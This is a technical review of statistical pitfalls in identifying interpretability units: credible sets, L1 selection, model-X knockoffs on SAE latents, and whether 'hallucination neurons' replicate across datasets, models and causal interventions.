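Each effect then gives one credible set. Suppose variants 1 and 2 are identical, variants 3 and 4 are identical, and the causal ones are 1 and 4. With enough data, SuSiE returns the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4}. All four variants have PIPs of about 0.5, so a reader could not tell from the PIPs alone which variants are alternatives to each other.

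FINEMAP, another widely used method, searches over combinations of causal variants by adding, removing or exchanging one at a time. According to *FINEMAP-miss*, its default prior gives each of p variants a probability of about 1 in p of being causal, so the expected number of causal variants per region is about one. This would be a poor assumption for an attribute that thousands of neurons represent together.

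Wang and colleagues warn that a variant outside every credible set may still have an effect that the data were too weak to reveal. *Refining fine-mapping* uses the word "causal" loosely, for variants with a direct effect in the regression, and adds that only laboratory experiments can establish the biological mechanism.

### Distributed codes and split latents

In a distributed code, many neurons each carry a little of the same signal. Suppose each of 100 neurons contains the signal plus independent noise with nine times the signal's variance. Each neuron correlates at 0.32 with the signal and only 0.10 with any other neuron, but the average of all 100 correlates at 0.96 with the signal. A credible set would be the wrong summary because it means "at least one of these", while the signal is spread across all of them.

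SAE latents often divide a concept among them. An SAE might have separate latents for boredom, bad acting and weak plots, but none for negative reviews in general. Suppose half of all reviews are negative, and each of five latents is active on a different fifth of the negative ones. If the latents all fire at the same strength, each has a correlation of 0.33 with negative sentiment, and their sum has a correlation of 1. Any two of them are slightly negatively correlated, so grouping latents by correlation would not put them together.

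Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) account for both by treating a concept as a set of data points and asking how well it matches the set on which a unit is active. They derive conditions under which one neuron can represent a concept and under which several are needed. They also show that finding a neuron for each concept can give different pairings from finding a concept for each neuron.

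### Why L1 regression picks one almost arbitrarily

L1 regression, a sparse method that penalises the sum of absolute weights, hides groups of neurons that carry the same signal. If two neurons are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. Weights of 0.2 and 0, 0 and 0.2, or 0.1 and 0.1 give the same fit and penalty, so which weights the software returns depends on details of its implementation.

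Units that are merely similar have nearly the same problem. Suppose two units have measured correlations of 0.30 and 0.29 with the label and 0.95 with each other. In a linear L1 regression on standardised data with a penalty of 0.15, the first unit gets a weight of 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. The second unit's correlation with what is left to explain is

0.29 − 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1475

This is below the penalty, so its weight is exactly zero. With 1,000 prompts, the gap between the two measured correlations varies by about 0.01 from sample to sample, so a new sample could easily reverse the choice. Gao and colleagues' regression may therefore have left out some neurons that are just as informative about hallucination as the ones it kept.

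Testing the selected units afterwards does not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that a regression can select the wrong one of two identical variables and then give it a highly significant p-value. The elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared weights, tends to spread the weight across similar units. But in the example with variants 1 to 4, it selects all four, as if they all had effects.

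### Marginal and conditional association

The screens described so far test marginal association, which means that they ask whether a unit correlates with the label when the researcher ignores all other units. Conditional association asks whether the unit adds information about the label once the values of all the other units are known. A unit is null in this sense if

Y is independent of X(j), given all the other units

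where Y is the label and X(j) is the unit's activation. Suppose unit A has a correlation of 0.30 with hallucination, and unit B has a correlation of 0.95 with A but no other connection to hallucination. B's marginal correlation is 0.285, enough to pass any correction with 1,000 prompts, but its conditional association is zero.

Conversely, two variables can together determine a label even though neither has any marginal association with it. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two independent on-off variables and a label that is 1 when exactly one of them is on.

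A marginal test is enough for choosing a detector, since B detects hallucination almost as well as A. A claim that B *is* the hallucination neuron needs at least a conditional test. But if A and B are exact copies, neither adds anything to the other, so both are null under a conditional test. An SAE computes all its latents from the same, much shorter vector of activations, so the other latents may almost determine any one of them. Few latents would then have much conditional association with an attribute, even one that the layer represents clearly.

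Ordinary regression does not give reliable p-values for this question when there are many neurons. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 variables. An unrelated variable got a p-value below 0.05 about 17% of the time and below 0.001 about 1.5% of the time. When there are more variables than observations, the standard p-values don't exist.

### Model-X knockoffs, step by step

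Candès and colleagues avoid p-values by giving every variable a synthetic copy, its knockoff, to compete against. Their method controls the FDR for conditional association:

1. **Build the copies** without looking at the labels. If the researcher swaps any set of variables with their copies, the joint distribution of all the columns must stay the same. A copy therefore has the same relationships with the other variables as its original, but adds no information about the label.
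2. **Fit one model** to the originals and copies together, and compute W(j) for each variable. A common choice is the absolute weight of the original minus the absolute weight of its copy.
3. **Compare the signs.** For a null variable, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W(j) is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of variables with W ≤ −t therefore estimates the number of null variables with W ≥ t.
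4. **Choose the threshold.** The knockoff+ rule takes the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects every variable with W at or above it.

Suppose 14 units have W values of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, −0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, −0.15, 0.10 and −0.05, and q is 0.20. Some of the possible thresholds are:

| t | Units with W ≥ t | Units with W ≤ −t | Estimated false share |
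|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 6 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.40 | 6 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.20 | 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 11 | 2 | 27% |

The smallest threshold that meets the condition is 0.20, so the rule selects ten units. Because the numerator is at least 1, knockoff+ at q = 0.10 selects either no units or at least ten.

Building the copies is the hard part. If the variables jointly follow a bell curve, the researcher can construct the copies exactly from the variables' means and covariances. The simplest construction, called equicorrelated, gives every variable the same correlation with its copy. Candès and colleagues warn that in high dimensions this correlation tends to be close to 1, so the method can hardly distinguish originals from copies and has very low power. Using a better construction on Crohn's disease data, they made twice as many discoveries as the original study.

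### Knockoffs on sparse autoencoder latents

Enkhbayar used this method in November 2025 to select 129 of 512 Pythia-70M latents for sentiment, with 4,096 labelled sentences. Enkhbayar built equicorrelated Gaussian copies of the latents, fitted an L1 logistic regression to all 1,024 columns (the latents and copies together), and computed W from the weights. At the target FDR of 10%, the threshold for W was 0.158.

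The imbalance between positive and negative values of W is the evidence for a real signal. For 129 latents to pass at 10%, at most 11 could have W at or below −0.158. If the copies were valid, a split this uneven would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The method's FDR guarantee holds however the label depends on the latents, but it requires the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar therefore overstates the guarantee in saying that it holds for any underlying distribution. A Gaussian copy matches only the latents' means and covariances. Latent 26371, one of those selected, is active on 5.2% of sentences and zero on the rest. The Gaussian construction adds continuous noise to every value, so the copy is almost never exactly zero. Swapping the latent with its copy would be obvious, which violates the condition in step 1.

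How much this matters is an open question. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) showed that the FDR rises in proportion to the errors in the estimated distribution of each variable given the others. In *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), Gaussian copies controlled the FDR for simulated genotypes and Gaussian mixtures, but not for variables with frequent extreme values or when a random 30 of 100 variables were nonzero at a time. The last of these cases is the closest to SAE latents.

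Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*. They proved that, under certain conditions, Gaussian copies control the FDR in large samples if W depends only on means and covariances. On HIV mutation data, which are far from Gaussian, the FDR stayed near its target in almost all cases. But the theorem does not directly cover the weights in Enkhbayar's logistic regression, because they depend on more than means and covariances.

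*Deep Knockoffs* describes a check that would help, in which the researcher keeps the real latents, generates artificial labels from a known subset of them, runs the whole procedure many times, and counts the false hits. Repeating the analysis with new copies would also help, because Enkhbayar used one random seed and *SelectPFN* (2026) notes that results vary with the draw of the copies.

A latent that carries sentiment information may still miss the threshold because its effect is weak, because its copy is too similar to it, or because another latent carries the same information. Wang and colleagues note that when variables are very highly correlated, FDR control may select none of them, even when at least one clearly matters. The test therefore can't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 25% of the latents carry sentiment information and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

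The paper's 383 unselected latents had an average W of 0.011, so some of them may carry signal. If all of them were null, the average should be slightly below zero, because the threshold removes high positive values from this group but leaves the low negative ones.

A selected latent may only be a stand-in for one of the 32,256 SAE latents that Enkhbayar left out. The test conditions only on the other 511 included latents, so a latent can pass because it correlates with an excluded one.

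The lowest value of W was −0.445. A null latent is equally likely to get +0.445 or −0.445, so Knockoff+ uses the negative values to estimate the number of false hits. Enkhbayar interprets the most negative latents as "actively misleading" patterns that a simple correlation screen would have selected, but negative values are not evidence that the latents are misleading.

The 5.40-fold separation is the average W of the selected latents, 0.363, divided by the average absolute W of the others, 0.067. The two groups had to differ because the latents were selected by W. If half of all W values were zero and the rest were symmetric noise, selecting the positive ones would give a ratio of exactly 3, the top of the 2 to 3 range that the paper calls meaningful. The paper also reports a standardised difference (Cohen's d) of 1.79 between the groups, but splitting 512 random draws from a bell curve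 at the same point would give about 2.7.

The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used to train it. The paper attributes this figure in one place to the selected latents alone and in another to all the latents and their copies. The difference matters because a classifier with more inputs can fit its training sentences better, even when the inputs are random numbers. On 4,096 training sentences, a least-squares classifier would score about 72% with 1,024 random columns and about 57% with 129.

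### Reporting a group of units

A credible set of neurons would support a statement such as "at least one of these three neurons adds information about hallucination, with 95% probability". The researcher would list each neuron's PIP and the set's purity, which is the smallest absolute correlation between any two members. Wang and colleagues discard sets with a purity below 0.5, because a set of barely related variables does little to locate the effect. Computation is not a serious obstacle, since one pass of SuSiE over a million units, 1,000 prompts and ten effects takes on the order of ten billion operations.

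SuSiE's assumption that there are only a few effects is a bigger obstacle. In the example of 100 neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.10, no set of two or more would pass the purity rule. A better summary of such a code is the correlation between the neurons' combined activity and the attribute, measured on new prompts.

Reporting groups also changes what the FDR means. Suppose a screen selects 40 units that are all proxies for one relevant unit, plus four unrelated false hits. If the researcher counts all 40 as true, 4 of the 44 hits are false, or 9%. But the list contains only five separate findings, and four of them, or 80%, are false. Candès and colleagues make the same objection in genetics, where researchers often interpret a hit as a region but control the FDR for individual variants.

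Some recent work uses groups, but as parts of a model's representation, not as statistical credible sets. Block-sparse featurizers, which *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) builds on, replace an SAE's single directions with groups of directions that switch on together. This suits a concept that varies along several dimensions, which an ordinary SAE may split into many local pieces. But a group may not be coherent, and in the GGF paper's examples, groups from three comparison methods mixed unrelated objects.

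*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) analysed the whole set of latents active on a text and found that changes in this set did not match the changes in meaning that people would see. A researcher who reports a set therefore can't assume it will stay the same when the wording changes.

A group is also harder to interpret and edit than a single unit. Its members may share the attribute but differ in everything else they respond to, so one short description rarely fits them all. Switching off the whole group removes those other functions too, but switching off one member may change little if the rest carry the same signal. Even with only ten units, a researcher could switch off 1,023 different combinations.

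## Do selected neurons hold up on new data?

Selected neurons partly hold up on new data, and whether a finding replicates depends on what the second study changes. Neurons that researchers selected because they predict hallucinated answers to trivia questions also predict them on other factual questions, but they do much worse on other tasks, such as legal or moral questions. Repeating the selection also gives a partly different list of neurons.

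### Five kinds of replication

| What the second study changes | What success shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompts, which come from the same source | The correlation was not luck, and the new estimate is free of the winner's curse | Any confounder in that source is still there |
| The dataset | The correlation doesn't depend on one source's topics or templates | Both datasets may share a confounder, such as answer length |
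| The labels | The correlation doesn't depend on one judge or one definition of the attribute | Both sets of labels may share an error |
| The selection, which starts again from all the units | The search finds the same units again | Units outside the list may be just as informative |
| The model or its training seed | Training regularly produces such units | The units may still have no effect on the behavior |

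Selected neurons can predict an attribute on new prompts even if a second search would select mostly different neurons. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal and a search picks ten of them almost at random. Those ten will predict the attribute on new prompts, but a second search that also picks ten would, on average, pick only one of them again.

New labels matter because most labels come from an automatic judge. If the judge marks correct answers as wrong when their wording is unusual, a neuron that responds to unusual wording will look like a hallucination neuron, even on new prompts and datasets labeled by the same judge.

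### How a split leaks

A split leaks when information from the discovery set recurs in the confirmation set. In the earlier example of 2,000 prompts from 40 templates, a random split would almost certainly put all 40 templates on both sides. Since each template's answers all have the same label, a classifier can learn to predict the label by recognising the template. It could then score nearly 100% on the held-out prompts but 50% on new templates. To prevent this, all prompts from the same template should go on the same side of the split, as should all paraphrases of a question and all sampled answers to it.

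Test questions in public datasets can also repeat training questions. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from each of three datasets by hand. In TriviaQA, 33.6% of the checked questions had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set, and 71.7% of all test questions had an answer that also occurred there. For Natural Questions, which consists of search-engine queries, the figures were 32.5% and 63.6%. None of the repeats were exact duplicates, so a search for identical questions would have missed them. A simple program that returned the answer to the most similar training question got 81.5% of the repeated TriviaQA questions right, but none of those with new answers.

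In a neuron screen, a paraphrase of a question usually has the same label and similar activations. If a third of the test questions have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the classifier is right on 95% of those and 60% of the others, its overall accuracy is about 72%, but its accuracy on new questions is only 60%.

Paraphrased test questions leak less when the set of prompts used to select neurons is small. TriviaQA's training set has 78,785 questions, so a random 2,000 of them would contain paraphrases of only about 1% or 2% of the test questions. In a set that small, shared templates are a bigger problem than paraphrases. A split of any size also leaks if the researcher selects neurons on all the prompts and only then divides them to train and test a classifier.

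### Hallucination neurons on new factual questions

The neurons that Gao and colleagues selected in December 2025 as predictors of hallucination are the best-tested example. The researchers sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, left out questions that the model declined to answer, and kept the rest only if all ten answers were correct or all ten were wrong. An L1 regression on 1,000 questions of each kind then selected less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models.

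The regression's training data also included each neuron's activity on the rest of the response, always labelled as not hallucinated, to make the regression less likely to select neurons that are active throughout. The paper's formula for the labels swaps hallucinated and correct answers, which contradicts its written description. This is probably a misprint, but anyone following the formula would select neurons associated with correct answers.

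Gao and colleagues sampled one answer per question and kept equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested the TriviaQA classifier, unchanged, on NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions), on biomedical questions from BioASQ, and on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist. The table shows the accuracy with the selected neurons, then with the same number of random neurons.

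| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
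| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons scored 14 to 20 points higher than the random ones on TriviaQA and 7 to 17 points higher on the other two factual datasets. The correlation therefore held on both new prompts and new datasets. But the random neurons also scored well above 50% on TriviaQA, so neurons outside the selected set carry information about hallucination too.

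The results on invented things are harder to interpret. A model that answers honestly has to say it doesn't know the medicine, and the training data contained no such refusals. A classifier may therefore score high by telling answers from refusals, which can be easy. In Mistral 7B, even a classifier using random neurons scored 80.9%. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the selection kept only about nine neurons, the classifier scored 43.1%, worse than guessing.

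In the blog post *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen repeats the selection on Gemma 3 4B and reports 38 neurons with a held-out accuracy of 76.5%, almost the same as the original result of about 35 neurons and 76.9%.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They report a stronger result than the original study on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison is not valid because the two studies use different measures. Their gap of 0.311 on TriviaQA is an AUROC of 0.811 minus 0.5, while the original gap of 0.149 is an accuracy minus the accuracy of random neurons. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.811 corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 73%. The same classifier would then be 31 points above chance in AUROC but at most about 23 in accuracy, and its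 gap over random neurons would be smaller still if those neurons beat chance.

Cavus and colleagues also say that the original gaps came from a different model family, but the three numbers they quote match the original results for Gemma 3 4B. A fairer comparison uses their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hallucinated and on correct answers. Both classifiers below learned from TriviaQA on Gemma 3 4B:

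| Tested on | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |

The re-test confirms that a few neurons can detect hallucination, using nine neurons where the original used about 35. It performed better than the original on BioASQ and worse on the other two datasets.

### Other tasks

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, moved further from trivia. They took six tasks and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained a separate classifier for each task, and tested every classifier on every task. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task a classifier had learned from and 0.563 on the others. All five models showed the drop, which ranged from 0.160 to 0.294. These are the averages over the models:

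| Trained on | Trivia | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (free text) | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal (five options) | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial (three options) | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science (four options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral (two options) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
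| Code (two options) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each domain has its own hallucination neurons, but the tasks also differ in their answer formats. Only the trivia questions ask for free text. The financial task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task is to say whether a program has a security flaw. Few people would call a wrong answer on either of those two tasks a hallucination.

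Answer format could also explain the transfers with an AUROC below 0.5. In Nemotron Mini 4B, the code classifier had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, too low to be chance. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that the same neurons signal hallucination in one domain and correct answers in another. A neuron that tracks which option the model chose would give the same result. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time in two datasets. In one, 80% of its "yes" answers and 20% of its "no" answers are wrong, and in the other these shares are reversed. A neuron that is active whenever the model answers "yes" predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.8 in the first dataset and 0.2 in the second.

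Legal and science questions transferred best to each other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both need structured reasoning, but both are also multiple-choice tests with four or five options. Running the trivia questions in a multiple-choice format would help separate the effect of domain from the effect of format.

The individual numbers are noisy because the test sets had only 26 to 264 questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trivia classifier did better on the 26 moral questions (0.876) than the classifier trained on moral questions (0.805). The paper also gives two sets of AUROCs for classifiers tested on their own task, and these differ by as much as 0.23 for the same model and task. The two sets have similar averages (0.783 and 0.793), so the overall drop is much better established than the result of any single transfer.

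Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868 across all six transfers between TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. However, AUROC only measures ranking. The BioASQ classifier had an AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA but a balanced accuracy of 0.502, which is about chance, so it would have been useless there without a new cut-off.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Cavus and colleagues used only short factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi never tested transfer from one factual dataset to another. The studies also labelled their data differently. Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, which removes most lucky guesses. Vaddi and Vaddi labelled each of the model's generated answers as right or wrong. If a model guesses on 40% of two-option questions and knows the rest, a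 quarter of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Even a perfect detector of guessing would then predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.875.

The studies also have no models in common, but this is a less likely explanation. The drop occurred in all five of Vaddi and Vaddi's models, and transfer from TriviaQA to the other factual datasets worked in all of the original study's six models.

How well a classifier transfers to similar questions can vary between models. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one set of medical exam questions and tested them on another. The AUROC on the second set was 0.762 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.511 for Meditron 7B, a medical model. Meditron's classifier reached only 0.612 on the questions it was trained on.

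### Repeating the selection

Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the selection finds the same neurons again. They repeated it on five bootstrap samples of the prompts and measured the overlap between each pair of lists with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = neurons in both lists / neurons in at least one list

The average was 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. At these averages, two lists of equal length share about 62% to 82% of their neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar average of 0.467 when they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds.

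The lists of selected neurons could overlap less on new prompts, because bootstrap samples are all drawn from the original prompts and share their chance correlations. Even with shuffled labels, bootstrap lists would have some neurons in common, while lists from separate sets of prompts would have almost none.

Changing the penalty changed the list even more. Cavus and colleagues fitted a second regression that penalises squared weights (L2) and took as many of its top neurons as the L1 regression had selected. The two lists shared one neuron out of ten for TriviaQA, two out of eight for BioASQ and none out of four for NQ-Open. Nguyen's top-ranked neuron disappeared from the classifier when the L1 penalty was weaker.

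One would expect this when L1 regression picks almost arbitrarily among similar neurons. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron outside the list. They don't report how often this is true of randomly chosen neurons, so it may be just as common among the rest. Part of the correlation may also come from how both studies measure activity. They divide each neuron's contribution by the size of its layer's total output, so a change in that total shifts the measured values of all the neurons in the layer together.

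The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none. Four shared neurons is far more than two random draws from 348,160 would produce (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷), but neurons that respond to answer length or to refusals could recur just as easily as neurons specific to hallucination. One of the four, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's BioASQ list, which makes it a reasonable candidate for further tests.

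To test whether selection is needed, Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons of one layer by AUROC in four models and compared the top neurons with random ones. The top neurons did better only in small groups, mainly those with fewer than 50 neurons. With about 300 neurons, random groups did equally well. Rankings at two different token positions shared fewer than four of their top 50 neurons.

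They conclude that many neurons share the hallucination signal, but their data support this much better for one model than for the other three. They pooled four medical datasets with very different hallucination rates. Meditron, for example, gave wrong answers to 74% of the questions in one dataset and 5% in another. A classifier that knew only which dataset a question came from would already do well, as a calculation from the paper's counts shows:

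| Model | AUROC from the dataset's name alone | AUROC of the classifier | AUROC of 500 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.76 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.77 | 0.796 | 0.789 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.808 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.863 | 0.859 |

The datasets differ in style and format, so almost any few hundred neurons could be used to tell which dataset a question came from. The success of random neurons in PMC-LLaMA and Meditron is therefore weak evidence about hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dataset explains much less, but 500 random neurons still nearly matched the classifier.

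### What happened when researchers changed the neurons

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured what they call over-compliance. Over-compliance includes accepting a false premise, trusting misleading text, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and following harmful instructions. It generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model. This is evidence that the neurons affect over-compliance, which is not the behavior used to select them.

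The re-tests measured factual answers and found little effect. Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, which changed the hallucination rate on the task they were selected for by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.32). Tripling the neurons' activations changed it even less. Vankadaru and colleagues compared steering through selected neurons with control interventions in 16 combinations of model and dataset. None of the differences was significant after correction, although some test sets contained fewer than 50 hallucinated answers.

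Cavus and colleagues reported that suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B significantly lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, from 0.496 to 0.472. If these neurons promote hallucination, suppressing them should have raised accuracy or left it unchanged. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 0.482, so only 1 of the 2.4 percentage points is specific to the selected neurons. The significance test compared suppressing the selected neurons with the unchanged model, not with suppressing random neurons.

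In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ from 0.486 to 0.477. Suppressing random neurons raised it to 0.504, a change twice as large. A drop of 0.9 points is only four or five questions in 500. Five changed answers, all in the same direction, would give a p-value of 0.06, so the reported p-value of 0.026 probably comes from pooling the five runs. If those runs used the same questions, they are not independent.

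The odd direction may come from how Cavus and colleagues selected neurons. They kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, while Gao and colleagues changed only those with positive weights. A neuron with a negative weight is more active on correct answers, so suppressing it could well make the model less accurate.

Refusals are another possible explanation, because Cavus and colleagues counted them as incorrect. If suppressing the neurons makes a model less willing to answer, it will give fewer correct answers and fewer invented ones, and its accuracy will fall. That would agree with the original finding about compliance. Counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether this happened. Counting refusals as incorrect also affects which neurons are selected. A question that the model always declines is labeled "hallucinated", so a neuron that responds to refusals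 could be selected.

### Other models and training seeds

Some apparent replications in a second model use a close relative of the first. MedGemma 4B is a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, so its neurons keep the same indices and much of their function. Gao and colleagues likewise applied their classifiers to the base models, before instruction tuning, and found AUROCs well above chance. This suggests the signal existed before instruction tuning, but not that a separately trained model would develop it.

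In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons across separately trained models by their activity. They ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through two models and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They call two neurons Rosetta neurons if each is the other's closest match by correlation.

Most neurons have no match, even between two models that differ only in their random seed. Larger models have more matching neurons, but a smaller share of their neurons match. Two Pythia models with 410 million parameters had 5,178 matches among 98,304 neurons (about 5%), while the smallest pair, with 14 million parameters, had 517 among 3,072 (17%). Two untrained models of the larger size had only 106 matches, so the matches are not just an artifact of the method. But the matching rule sets no minimum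 correlation, so some matched neurons may be only loosely similar.

If hallucination neurons have matches as often as typical neurons do, which they may not, about two of the 35 in a model like Gemma 3 4B would have a match after retraining with another seed. Dravid and colleagues found that matching neurons tend to respond to narrower, more coherent features than neurons without a match, and one of their experiments suggests that they also hold up better on new data. They took two neurons that responded to JavaScript code in one text collection, one with a match in another model and one without, and used each to pick out JavaScript from a separate collection of code. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the matching neuron scored 0.98 and the other 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random choice. The experiment compared only one pair, but the same test would be easy to run on a list of selected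 neurons.

SAE latents can also vary between SAEs trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on one feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's random seed. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents, and only 30% were shared across seeds.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among smaller SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many latents reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. Agreement was probably higher because the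 model was different and the dictionary was smaller. A stricter one-to-one matching rule, closer to those in earlier work, gave nearly the same matches.

The latents that rarely reappeared were active less often and mostly responded to surface features such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. But as a group, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. A latent that doesn't reappear with a new seed may therefore reflect something real in the model that the new SAE divides up differently. A researcher can check this by measuring how well the new SAE's latents, taken together, predict the attribute.

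When two models have no matching units, a study can still replicate a pattern by repeating the whole screen in the second model. Earlier work had found latents in Gemma 2 2B that distinguish entities the model knows from ones it doesn't. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, searched for the same kind of latent in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. The best one had an AUROC of 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898), and the signal again peaked in the middle layers. A similar search therefore succeeded in a second model, but showing that the two latents respond to the same text would require running both models on the same prompts and comparing the latents' activity.

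## Do neurons that correlate with a behavior cause it?

Some do, but the correlation doesn't show which ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested 405 SAE latents, each strongly associated with a particular next token. Removing the latent made the model specifically worse at predicting that token in 45% of cases. A unit can therefore pass every statistical test even though changing it has no detectable effect on the behavior.

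### What a causal mediator is

A causal mediator is a unit through which a prompt affects the output. The prompt must change the unit's activity, and that change must in turn change the output. To measure this, a researcher compares a prompt x, which tends to produce the behavior, with a similar prompt x′, which does not. M(x) is the unit's activation on x, and Y(x, m) is the output when the model runs on x with the unit held at the value m. The total effect of switching prompts is

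total effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

The indirect effect is the part that passes through the unit:

indirect effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

The model runs on x′ in both terms of the indirect effect, and only the unit's value differs. Suppose a model invents an answer 60% of the time when a prompt asks where an obscure musician was born, and 10% of the time when the musician is famous. If the researcher runs the famous prompt with one neuron set to its value from the obscure prompt, the rate rises to 15%. The neuron's indirect effect is 5 percentage points out of a total effect of 50, and the other 45 points come through other routes.

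*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured effects of this kind for attention heads, the parallel components of a layer's attention. Each prompt gave a website's name and IP address, then asked for either the address or the website's category. Copying a head's output from the address prompt into the category prompt tests whether the head is sufficient to make the model more likely to give the address. Copying in the other direction tests whether the head is necessary. The results can differ because a head may be able to trigger an answer that the model would also have given without it.

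### Other explanations for the correlation

A unit can correlate with a behavior without mediating it:

| Explanation | Example | What happens if a researcher changes the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | The neuron's activity makes an invented answer more likely | The behavior changes |
| Unused signal | The neuron tracks whether the model knows the musician, but the output barely depends on it | Little or nothing |
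| By-product | The neuron copies an earlier neuron that does affect the answer | Little or nothing |
| Shared cause | The neuron responds to rare names, which also lead to invented answers by another route | Little or nothing |

All four can produce the same correlation, the same p-value and the same accuracy on new prompts.

In some screens, the behavior may also have caused the activity. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. Gao and colleagues measured their hallucination neurons on the answer tokens. By the second token of a wrong answer, a neuron may be responding to the mistake the model has already written. Measuring activity on the last token of the prompt avoids this problem.

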